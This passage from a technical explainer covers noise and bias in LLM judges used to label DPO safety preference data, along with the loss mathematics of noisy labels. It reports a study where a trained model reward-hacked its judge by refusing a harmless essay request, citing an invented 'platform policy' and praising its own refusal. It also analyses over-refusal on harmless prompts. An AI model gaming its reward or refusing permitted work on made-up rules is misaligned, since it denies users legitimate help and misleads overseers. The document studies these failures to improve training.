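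The gap averaged only 10 points on RewardBench, where every pair has a chosen and a rejected response. Raw agreement there ranged from 83% for Qwen 3 8B to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which corresponds to noise rates of about 17% and 4%. These rates are a better guide for a developer whose pairs contrast clearly, such as an answer paired with a refusal, while the MT-Bench results better show the risk for a dataset full of near-ties.

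A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B, which Lyu and Rahmani used, ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench by kappa but second to last on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items with objectively correct answers. Its raw agreement was 84% on MT-Bench and 66% on JudgeBench.

Using a newer or larger judge doesn't reliably help. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases from MiniMax on four datasets. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant improvement only between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the larger of these two models raised accuracy from 46% to 62%.

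### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early description of the bias, found it strong in all three judges tested, most of which favoured the first position.

Position bias now varies widely between models. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. The team switched off built-in reasoning in seven of the models to keep the comparison fair, so those models might do better in normal use.

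The bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found only 4 points of position bias in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order of the responses in 908 comparisons. It picked whichever response came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second position in that test, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller study, it gave the first response a majority of its votes on 21 of 29 questions.

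Harder comparisons usually make verdicts less stable. In Norman and colleagues' study, reversing the order of the responses changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses that contained advertising. Their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the most stable judge. These rates include changes to or from a tie, so not every inconsistency would reverse a DPO label.

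Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how much one model's win rate over another in safety verdicts changed when its responses switched positions. The largest change was 29 points, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, which favoured the second response. They round this to "up to 30%" in their conclusion.

The effect of position bias on a DPO dataset depends on how the script orders the responses in each pair. If the script always lists the refusal first, a judge that favours the first position will systematically favour refusals, on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If the script shuffles the responses, the errors favour neither refusals nor answers, but they still cluster in pairs whose responses are close in quality.

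### What swapping the order removes

A small model of the judge makes the effect of swapping clear. Suppose its preference for response 1 over response 2, measured in log-odds, is the sum of three terms: q, the real difference in quality; f, the pull of an irrelevant feature such as an apology; and b, a bonus for appearing first. The probability that it picks response 1 is then

- σ(q + f + b) when response 1 comes first, and
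- σ(q + f − b) when response 1 comes second.

The average of these two probabilities is above one half exactly when q + f is above zero, so the position term b has no effect on the final label, however large it is. The feature term f still affects the label, because an apology stays with its response when the order is swapped.

In the Python question discussed earlier, suppose the answer is response 1, with q = 0.5 in favour of the answer, f = −0.8 because the refusal opens with an apology, and b = 1. When the answer comes first, the total is 0.5 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.7, and the judge picks the answer. When the refusal comes first, the total is 0.5 − 0.8 − 1 = −1.3, and the judge picks the refusal. The average is −0.3, which favours the refusal, so the label is wrong even though the developer checked both orders.

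Many judges return a verdict without probabilities. The developer can then discard any pair whose winner changes with the order. In this example the verdicts conflict and the pair is discarded, which is better than keeping a wrong label. But if the pull of the apology were −2, the judge would pick the refusal in both orders, and the pair would pass the check with a wrong label. Agreement between the two orders shows only that the combined pull of quality and irrelevant features is larger than the position bonus.

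The check also removes pairs unevenly. The ones it drops are those where q + f is small, so it mostly loses close comparisons.

### Apologies, length and related models

Apologies are the clearest example of a bias that swapping the order of responses doesn't remove. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant averaged results over both orders in their apology tests and still found large effects. They inserted "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before the full original response. In their illustration, that response consists of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. A judge that favours such a response is rewarding it for claiming to refuse, even though it goes on to comply.

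The paper's 98% figure for this effect is a net win rate, the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the share the original won. The figure is for GPT-4 Turbo, and the results table lists it as 97. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) later cited it as evidence that an apologetic prefix shifts judges' preferences by up to 98%, which is accurate only when the two responses are otherwise identical.

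The 15-point shift in win rates between different models is more relevant to ordinary DPO pairs, whose responses differ in substance. The 98% figure matters when two samples from the same model are almost identical. Judges also differed in the direction of their bias. Cohere's Command R penalised the apologetic copy by 49 points, while Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

A judge that prefers apologies often gives the right label on harmful prompts, but for the wrong reason, since most refusals there should win. The same preference leads it to favour over-refusal on harmless prompts. A developer who tests the judge only on harmful prompts could easily miss this problem.

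Verbosity bias, a preference for longer responses regardless of quality, looks much smaller than it once did. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They used a single prompt, though, and a correlation near zero could also hide opposite biases on different pairs. But when Yang, Hou and Yang padded responses with a harmless but useless string, about 13% of verdicts changed for the MiniMax judges and 55% for the smallest Qwen3. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons, longer rewrites with the same meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, and in the near-identical pairs, most judges that reacted preferred the shorter version.

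Judges may also favour text from models related to them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges prefer the outputs of "student" models trained on data that the judge or a related model generated. Swapping the order of the responses can't correct this either. The bias has little effect if both responses come from the same model, but it could distort labels in a dataset that mixes responses from several models.

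### Why repeatability isn't correctness

Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a judge repeats its verdict on the same input, so a judge that always picked the first response would get the maximum score of 1. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, 0.992, and the worst position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and had the second-worst position bias.

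Repeated runs can help identify close pairs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant set their judges to always choose the most likely verdict, yet GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. They attribute this partly to small numerical differences in how servers process batches of requests. Such differences can change a verdict only when the judge rates the two responses almost equally, so an unstable verdict often indicates a close pair. A stable verdict may reflect either a clear difference between the responses or a strong bias in the judge.

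For DPO, a stable bias in the judge is worse than instability, because an unstable judge makes most of its errors on pairs where it hardly matters which response is preferred.

Rewording a judge's prompt is a stronger test than rerunning the same prompt, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that one safety judge's verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.75 across three equivalent versions of its prompt. The paper notes that this measures consistency and that all three versions may share the same systematic errors.

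Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can improve accuracy. Three judges that are each 70% accurate would reach about 78% by majority vote if their errors were independent. Yang, Hou and Yang found that errors across repeated votes from the same model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

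A panel of judges works better when its members are chosen for opposite biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three models, two of which favoured answers in opposite positions. This panel was more robust than a panel of all the large models or one of all the small models, but apologies and the position of the answers still affected its judgments.

### Judges on difficult safety material

A judge that does well on ordinary responses may do badly on unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by comparing the verdicts of four classifiers with human labels for 6,642 responses from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful content. The classifiers, all run locally, were Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and a trained classifier from HarmBench. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, accuracy was often close to the 50% expected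 from guessing. Even when testers sent harmful requests unmodified, the HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of the responses from one model and 58% of those from another.

The sample was deliberately hard. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, and they found just 22% of them harmful. The filter had removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of 900 plain refusals and 55% of 100 confusing responses. Its overall accuracy is almost 95%, but a test on only the confusing responses would show 55%, close to chance.

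The human annotators may also have used a different standard from the classifiers, since they counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. The result therefore doesn't give a noise rate for DPO labelling, and it doesn't cover large general-purpose models. Relying on agreement between judges is still risky, because for some types of request the four classifiers were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

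In safety training, it matters both when a judge misses unsafe responses and when it flags safe ones. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested seven automated judges on Chinese questions and responses, including many questions reworded to disguise their intent. On the reworded questions, no judge was best at both catching unsafe responses and avoiding false alarms. The reference labels came mostly from several language models, with experts checking samples, so they may share some of the judges' errors.

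Harmfulness is harder to judge than refusal. *PowerBench* (2026), which studies how models respond to requests that would shift power, compared six candidate judges with five human annotators on 60 transcripts. The judge it adopted agreed with the annotators about refusals 88% of the time, and panels of three or five judges did no better. None of the six candidates reached useful agreement with the annotators on harmfulness.

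### When a model trains against the judge

A judge with high agreement on a fixed test set may still train a model poorly. Liu, Yu and colleagues used their judges' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, with gpt-oss-120b as an independent check. Models trained with judges that didn't reason soon earned nearly the maximum score from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Larger judges delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

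Models trained with reasoning judges kept improving when gpt-oss-120b scored them. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b wouldn't have predicted this advantage over judges that didn't reason. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 86 for agreement on the team's 100-point scale, and the model trained with it kept improving. A judge with 14 billion parameters that didn't reason scored 90 with the help of rubrics, but the model trained with it hacked the reward.

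However, the apparent success was another form of hacking. The best-scoring model, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it declined, cited an invented "platform policy", and added a note praising its own refusal. The team found the same strategy in all 100 examples they inspected. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept rewarding the strategy even after they rewrote its prompt to target it. On a different test, another judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

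DPO with a fixed set of pairs gives the model much less opportunity to discover such tricks. That protection weakens if the developer repeats the process with new responses from the trained model and the same judge. A made-up policy that wins a few comparisons in one round can become more common in the next.

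## What wrong labels do to the DPO loss

Once the judge has labelled the pairs, its mistakes affect the model only through the DPO loss, −log σ(s). Developers watch this loss during training, but a falling loss doesn't show that the labels are good. If the judge's errors are systematic, the loss can fall almost to zero as the model learns the wrong preferences. Random errors keep the loss high even when the model has learned the right ones.

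### The first step

Training starts at s = 0 on every pair, where the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 whatever the labels are.

Each label then pushes the model towards the recorded winner with a weight proportional to σ(−s). Let m be the margin in favour of the response that really is better. A correct label has s = m and pushes the right way with weight σ(−m). A wrong label has s = −m and pushes the wrong way with weight σ(m). At m = 0 both weights are one half, so flipping a label exactly reverses that pair's gradient. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the average push is

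(1 − ε) × ½ − ε × ½ = (1 − 2ε)/2

At the start of DPO training, the loss gradient with respect to the reward margin has magnitude ½ for every pair, and a wrong label reverses its sign. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the average gradient is therefore 1 − 2ε times what it would be with clean labels. A noise rate of 10% reduces it by a fifth, and a rate of 40% reduces it by four fifths.

More data can compensate for wrong labels. The push shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε but the scatter around it doesn't, so keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove an error bound with the same factor for a corrected version of the loss. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root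 of the number of pairs.

The two weights are equal only at the start. When m reaches 2, a correct label has weight 0.12, while a wrong one moves the model in the opposite direction with weight 0.88, more than seven times as much. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) finds that in simplified (log-linear) models, swapping a label shifts the pair's gradient by the same amount throughout training, because the weights always add up to 1. Dropping the weight isn't a simple fix, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it.

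### The lowest loss that random errors allow

As the margin grows, correct labels push less and wrong ones push more, until they balance:

(1 − ε) σ(−m) = ε σ(m), which gives m = log((1 − ε)/ε)

At ε = 0.1 this margin is 2.20. Out of ten similar pairs, nine correct labels push with weight 0.1 each and one wrong label pushes back with weight 0.9, so further training has no average effect. The expected loss at any margin is

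L(m) = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

At the balance point σ(m) = 1 − ε, and the loss takes its lowest possible value, the binary entropy of the noise rate:

H(ε) = −(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) − ε log ε

| Noise rate ε | Initial push, compared with clean labels | Lowest expected loss | Margin at that loss | Shift in log-probability gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.325 | 2.20 | 22.0 |
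| 0.2 | 60% | 0.500 | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.611 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.673 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, the margin divided by β, follows from a theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). If a share α of raters prefers one response, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of that response over the other by (α/(1 − α)) to the power 1/β. Random errors at rate ε correspond to α = 1 − ε.

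Suppose the reference model over-refuses, and gives the refusal of the Python question a log-probability 10 higher than the answer's. With 20% noise, ideal training raises the answer's log-probability relative to the refusal's by 13.9, which makes the answer more likely than the refusal. With 30% noise the increase is only 8.5, and the refusal remains more likely. Random errors can therefore leave existing over-refusal in place, even though they favour neither refusals nor answers.

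A high loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned little. At 30% noise, the best possible loss is only 0.08 below the starting value, yet at that loss the margin favours the better response on every pair. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets and flipped up to half of the labels at random. One dataset concerned willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that can't communicate), and the other a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's internal representations separated preferred from rejected statements much better on the acausal trade dataset, and accuracy began its steady decline at a higher noise rate there than on the safety dataset. The same noise rate can therefore reduce accuracy more when the model represents the distinction poorly.

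The floor in the table assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, that one response in each pair is better, that the model is flexible enough to reach the ideal margin, and that the loss is measured on pairs it hasn't trained on. Ties raise the floor because a pair of equally good responses with a random label contributes 0.693 however long training lasts. If a fifth of the pairs are ties and 10% of the rest are mislabeled, the floor is 0.2 × 0.693 + 0.8 × 0.325 ≈ 0.40.

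### How training loss gets below the floor

A dataset usually contains each pair once, with one label. A large model can memorise each label, including the wrong ones, so its training loss can approach zero whether the noise rate is below or above 50%.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) follows this process in small classification networks trained with 40% of labels corrupted. After five passes through the data, the networks still predicted the correct label for 96% of the mislabelled examples, and their accuracy on the noisy training labels was close to 60%. Memorisation began around the tenth pass, and by the 200th the networks reproduced almost all of the wrong labels. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between the third and sixth passes and then declined.

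Language models can memorise much sooner. *Zephyr* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model that reached perfect accuracy on its training pairs after one epoch (one full pass) of DPO. The model must therefore have fitted any wrong labels in those pairs too.

The training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on new pairs only during the first epoch, when every batch consists of pairs the model hasn't yet trained on. A sudden drop at the start of the second epoch suggests memorisation. A developer who wants to compare the loss with the floor should use first-epoch or held-out values.

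The evidence on whether memorisation does harm is mixed. The *Zephyr* model that scored best on two chat benchmarks was trained with DPO for three epochs. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also trained for up to three epochs, but evaluation loss was lowest and accuracy highest at the end of the first epoch. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, tended to decline after only a quarter of an epoch, while the model kept moving away from the reference model. In their CompassDPO study, Liu and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on safety data for three epochs and saw validation margin and accuracy stagnate or worsen as a few pairs came to dominate the gradient. This last result is the most relevant to safety training with an automatic judge, and it favours stopping early.

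### Why the loss doesn't reveal the noise rate

A developer usually can't use the table to infer the noise rate from the loss, because a judge's errors are rarely uniform. If they were perfectly uniform, a loss of 0.500 on new pairs would indicate 20% noise.

If half of a dataset's pairs are clear and the judge labels them all correctly, while the other half are close and it mislabels 40% of them, the average noise rate is 20%. The clear pairs have a floor of zero and the close ones a floor of 0.673, so the overall floor is (0 + 0.673)/2 ≈ 0.337, not the 0.500 that a uniform 20% noise rate would give. Anyone who used the table to infer the noise rate from this floor would get about 10%, half the true figure.

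The model reaches 0.337 only if it can distinguish clear pairs from close ones. Otherwise it has to treat them alike, and the floor returns to 0.500. If each pair has its own flip probability ε_x, as in the noise model of Xu and colleagues, the floor is the average of the entropies H(ε_x). Because entropy is concave, this average is never higher than the entropy of the average noise rate, so uneven errors make the labels look cleaner than they are.

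The loss also doesn't show whether a judge is mostly right or mostly wrong. H(0.9) equals H(0.1), so training can reach the same loss of 0.325 whether the judge is wrong on 90% of pairs or 10%. A sign error in the labelling script would therefore produce a normal loss curve. Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted loss has the same symmetry, since reversing every label and replacing each reliability weight w with 1 − w leaves it unchanged. They start from an ordinary DPO fit, which in effect assumes that the labels are mostly right.

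The loss on an individual pair is of limited use for detecting a wrong label. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible test based on that single label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), even when the true margin d is known. That is 12% for a margin of 2 and 38% for a margin of 0.5. Wrong labels are therefore hardest to detect on close pairs, where judges also make most of their difficulty-dependent errors.

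### When a systematic error lowers the loss

A model can predict systematic labeling errors from the text. If the judge always marks the refusal as chosen when a harmless prompt contains an alarming word, the model can learn that rule as easily as a correct one. Because these labels contain no randomness, the DPO loss can approach zero even though some are wrong.

The following table compares four judges on a dataset of pairs, each with one answer and one refusal. Half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless. In a tenth of all pairs, the prompt is harmless but contains an alarming word, as in the question about killing a Python process. The figures assume a model that fits the judge's labels as well as possible without memorising individual pairs.

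| Judge | Noise rate | Lowest loss on the judge's labels | Model's accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on harmless prompts with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 10% | 0.325 | 100% | 100% |
| Random errors | 30% | 0.611 | 100% | 100% |
| Reverses every harmless pair with an alarming word | 10% | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Always chooses the refusal | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The judges in the last two rows produce the best-looking curves, even though the last one is useless on harmless prompts. The curve for the erratic judge with 30% errors barely moves, yet the model trained on its labels ranks every pair correctly. These results are idealised and come from the formula. Real judges make several kinds of error at once, and real models don't generalise perfectly from noisy data.

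A held-out set doesn't expose the problem if the same judge labelled it. Suppose the model in the third row reaches a margin of 5 in favour of every label the judge would give. On new pairs with the judge's labels, its average loss is 0.007. With correct labels on the same pairs, the loss would be about 5 on each pair the judge reversed (a tenth of them), and the average over all pairs would be 0.51. Continued training in the same direction would lower the loss on the judge's labels and raise the loss on the correct ones.

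A small set of human labels therefore makes the loss much more useful. If people find that 10% of the judge's labels are wrong, uniform random errors would keep the loss on new judge-labelled pairs at or above 0.325. A value of 0.15 would mean that the model can predict at least some of the errors, or where they occur. The developer should then look for a feature that the mislabelled pairs share. (The new pairs mustn't reuse training prompts, or memorisation could produce the same result.)

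### What a growing margin can hide

Even with correct labels, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the chosen response, because the margin depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. In the earlier example, the chosen response gained 5 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 15, for a margin of 2. If training instead lowers them by 5 and 25, the margin is still 2 and the loss is still 0.13, but the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other responses.

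Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show how badly it can affect safety training. They used DPO to teach two models to refuse unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, a classifier marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. DPO reduced the loss as intended, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts.

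Wrong labels in the usual sense didn't cause this. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and breaking the ties at random gave similar results. When the model represents two refusals similarly, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other, and compliant responses can gain the lost probability. In a simpler experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply increased the probability of "Yes".

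Razin and colleagues measure the similarity with a score computed from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it produces as it reads each response. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. It correctly ranked groups of training pairs by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell, while the number of text edits between the responses did not. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Most of the pairs kept had one refusal and one compliant response, so a judge that abstains when both responses refuse would remove many of the harmful pairs without computing the score.

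Their theory also predicts that the probability of a chosen response falls more when the same response is rejected on another prompt, as happens with stock refusals in safety data. The probability of chosen refusals may therefore fall somewhat even when every label is right.

Published training curves show that the decline often starts after an initial rise. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports this pattern and attributes it partly to words that the two responses share. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the later decline to a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of most other responses and concentrates probability on the response that is already most likely. The effect grows stronger as the rejected response becomes very unlikely.

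The size of the decline varies. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, tracked the chosen reward, which is β times the change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began. This reward rose, then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward reached −25. The chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, but nearly all of the margin of 27 came from making the rejected responses less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of chosen responses also fell on test data, so the effect isn't confined to training pairs.

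The margin can also be positive while the model still prefers the rejected response. In the earlier example, the model starts with the refusal ahead of the Python answer by 10 in log-probability. If training narrows the lead to 2, the margin is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. Standard DPO logs would count the pair as correct, although the refusal is still about seven times as likely as the answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO can settle in this state when the reference model prefers the rejected response strongly enough.

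The usual measure is the share of pairs with a positive margin, which Chen and colleagues call reward accuracy. They contrast it with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Most of the tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. Part of the shortfall arises because longer responses have lower total probability. On one dataset, the DPO-trained Zephyr model scored 42% without a length adjustment and 54% with it.

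### What to monitor

The loss is still useful for catching crashes and memorisation, but a developer needs at least four other measurements to find out whether the model is learning the intended preferences.

| Quantity | Where to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against human labels | Held-out pairs, with harmful and harmless prompts separate | It stalls or falls while the training loss improves |
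| Margin | The same held-out pairs | It keeps growing but accuracy doesn't |
| Log-probability of chosen responses, minus the reference model's | Training and held-out pairs | It falls below zero |
| Refusal rate | New responses to harmful and harmless prompts, separately | It rises on harmless prompts or falls on harmful ones |

The human-labelled set can be small. With 200 harmless pairs and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a judge that fails on a whole category of prompt. The set should include many harmless prompts that contain alarming words, because a random sample may have only a few. An overall accuracy of 90% could mean 100% on harmful prompts and 80% on harmless ones.

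Chosen log-probabilities are worth checking early in training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to become less likely in each of the next three. They are therefore unlikely to recover with more training, at least with ordinary DPO in that setting. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that a positive chosen reward was a better guide for choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) than margin or accuracy. The tasks were customer-service simulations, so the finding may not apply to refusals.

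Margins can reverse as well. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) tracked chosen reward, rejected reward, margin and accuracy on pairs that the model generated during training. At first both rewards rose and the margin widened, but later the margin dropped sharply. Saving only the final model would have lost the better checkpoints from before the drop.

Refusal rates are the most direct check because they depend on what the model writes rather than how it scores two fixed texts. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the loss fell even as the model began to comply with harmful requests. Testing on XSTest would reveal both that failure and over-refusal. It is worth checking several times within the first epoch because some of the published declines begin early.

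### A loss that stays near 0.693

A flat curve can have causes other than very noisy labels. The learning rate may be too low, or a bug may keep the weights from changing. If β is very small, even large changes in log-probability produce a small margin. At β = 0.01, a relative shift of 20 gives a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598. The two responses may also be nearly identical. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a pair with identical responses adds only a constant to the loss. The two log-probabilities always change together, so the margin stays at zero and the constant is 0.693.

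A curve can also look flat when training is working. At 40% noise, the floor is 0.020 below the starting loss. Near that floor, random variation in the labels alone moves the average loss of a 64-pair batch by about 0.025 from one batch to the next. This can hide the improvement, but averaging over a few hundred batches would show it.

Two short training runs can separate these causes, because a model that can learn at all can memorise even random labels. The first run trains for many epochs on about 50 hand-labelled pairs, each contrasting a clear answer with a clear refusal. The second does the same with 50 random pairs from the real dataset, keeping the judge's labels. Both runs should start from the same model and use the same settings as the full run.

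| Cause of the flat curve | Loss on clear, hand-labelled pairs | Loss on random pairs with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, β or a bug | Stays near 0.693 | Stays near 0.693 |
| Near-identical responses | Falls towards zero | Stays high or falls slowly |
| Noisy labels | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

If both losses fall, the labels may still be correct but depend on a distinction too subtle for the model to apply to new pairs. Hand-labelling a couple of hundred pairs from the full dataset would settle whether they are correct by measuring the noise rate. If neither loss falls, a higher learning rate is worth trying on the small sets first. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, the lowest of three rates, one millionth, gave the best evaluation loss, so a rate that lowers the training loss faster may still produce a worse model.

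## Training on flipped labels, and loss functions that correct for them

The most direct way to measure the harm from wrong labels is to reverse some on purpose and train on the result. Liu and colleagues did this with safety data in their CompassDPO study and compared plain DPO with five other loss functions, most designed to tolerate bad labels.

### Reversing labels in a safety dataset

Liu and colleagues randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the safety labels in the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which has 26,874 training pairs. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and no previous safety training, for one epoch on each version.

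Each trained model then answered 798 test prompts. Two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard, marked the answers as safe or unsafe. Separately, GPT-4.1 mini compared the model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses and picked the safer one. The results for plain DPO were:

| Measure | Before training | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to MD-Judge | 73.3% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
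| Unsafe according to Nemotron | 26.9% | 19.2% | 17.4% | 23.9% | 25.2% |
| Safer than the chosen response, according to GPT-4.1 mini | 40.2% | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |

The measured harm depends on the evaluator. Flipping 30% of the labels adds 12 points to the unsafe rate with MD-Judge and 6 with Nemotron, and MD-Judge finds about three times as many unsafe answers throughout. With 10% flipped, one classifier shows a rise and the other a fall. Neither change is clear evidence of anything, because with 798 prompts the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points or more. (GPT-4.1 mini always saw the dataset's response first, so position bias may have shifted every figure in the last row.)

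The MD-Judge results roughly follow the 1 − 2ε rule, which applies to the first training step. DPO on the original labels lowered the unsafe rate by 16.2 points. With 10% of the labels flipped, DPO achieved 77% of that reduction, close to the rule's 80%. With 20% and 30% flipped, it achieved 43% and 26%, below the rule's 60% and 40%. At the 30% flip rate, training lowered the unsafe rate by only about 4 points.

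### Deriving cDPO and rDPO

Two well-known corrections assume that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. Write ℓ(s) = −log σ(s) for the ordinary loss on a recorded label and ℓ(−s) for the loss with that label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in a 2023 note, mixes the two:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(s) + ε ℓ(−s)

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

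rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(s) − ε ℓ(−s)] / (1 − 2ε)

The formulas look alike, but they change training in opposite directions. Since ℓ(−s) = ℓ(s) + s, they simplify to

cDPO loss = ℓ(s) + εs

rDPO loss = ℓ(s) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] s

cDPO therefore adds a penalty on the margin, and rDPO adds a bonus for it. Plain DPO raises the margin with weight σ(−s). Under cDPO the weight is σ(−s) − ε, which reaches zero at s = log((1 − ε)/ε). This caps the margin at 2.20 when ε = 0.1, and training pulls any larger margin back down. The cap applies to every pair separately, so the model gains nothing by memorising a label with an ever larger margin.

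Capping the margin doesn't remove the noise, though. With m again as the margin in favour of the better response, and a share ε of labels wrong at random, the expected cDPO loss is

[(1 − ε)² + ε²] ℓ(m) + 2ε(1 − ε) ℓ(−m)

This equals the expected loss of plain DPO with a noise rate of 2ε(1 − ε). On average, using cDPO on labels with 20% errors is like using plain DPO on labels with 32% errors.

rDPO does remove the noise on average. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct and s = m. With probability ε it is wrong and s = −m. The expected loss is

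{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε) ℓ(−m) − ε ℓ(m)]} / (1 − 2ε)

The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(m) / (1 − 2ε). Because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, this equals ℓ(m), the loss on the correct label, so the estimate is unbiased.

The price is variance. For a given pair, the rDPO loss takes one of two values, depending on whether the label is right, and these values differ by m/(1 − 2ε). Its variance is therefore

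ε(1 − ε) m² / (1 − 2ε)²

| ε | Margin cap in cDPO | Noise rate that cDPO imitates | Weight that rDPO adds to σ(−s) | Standard deviation of the rDPO loss at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 18% | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 32% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
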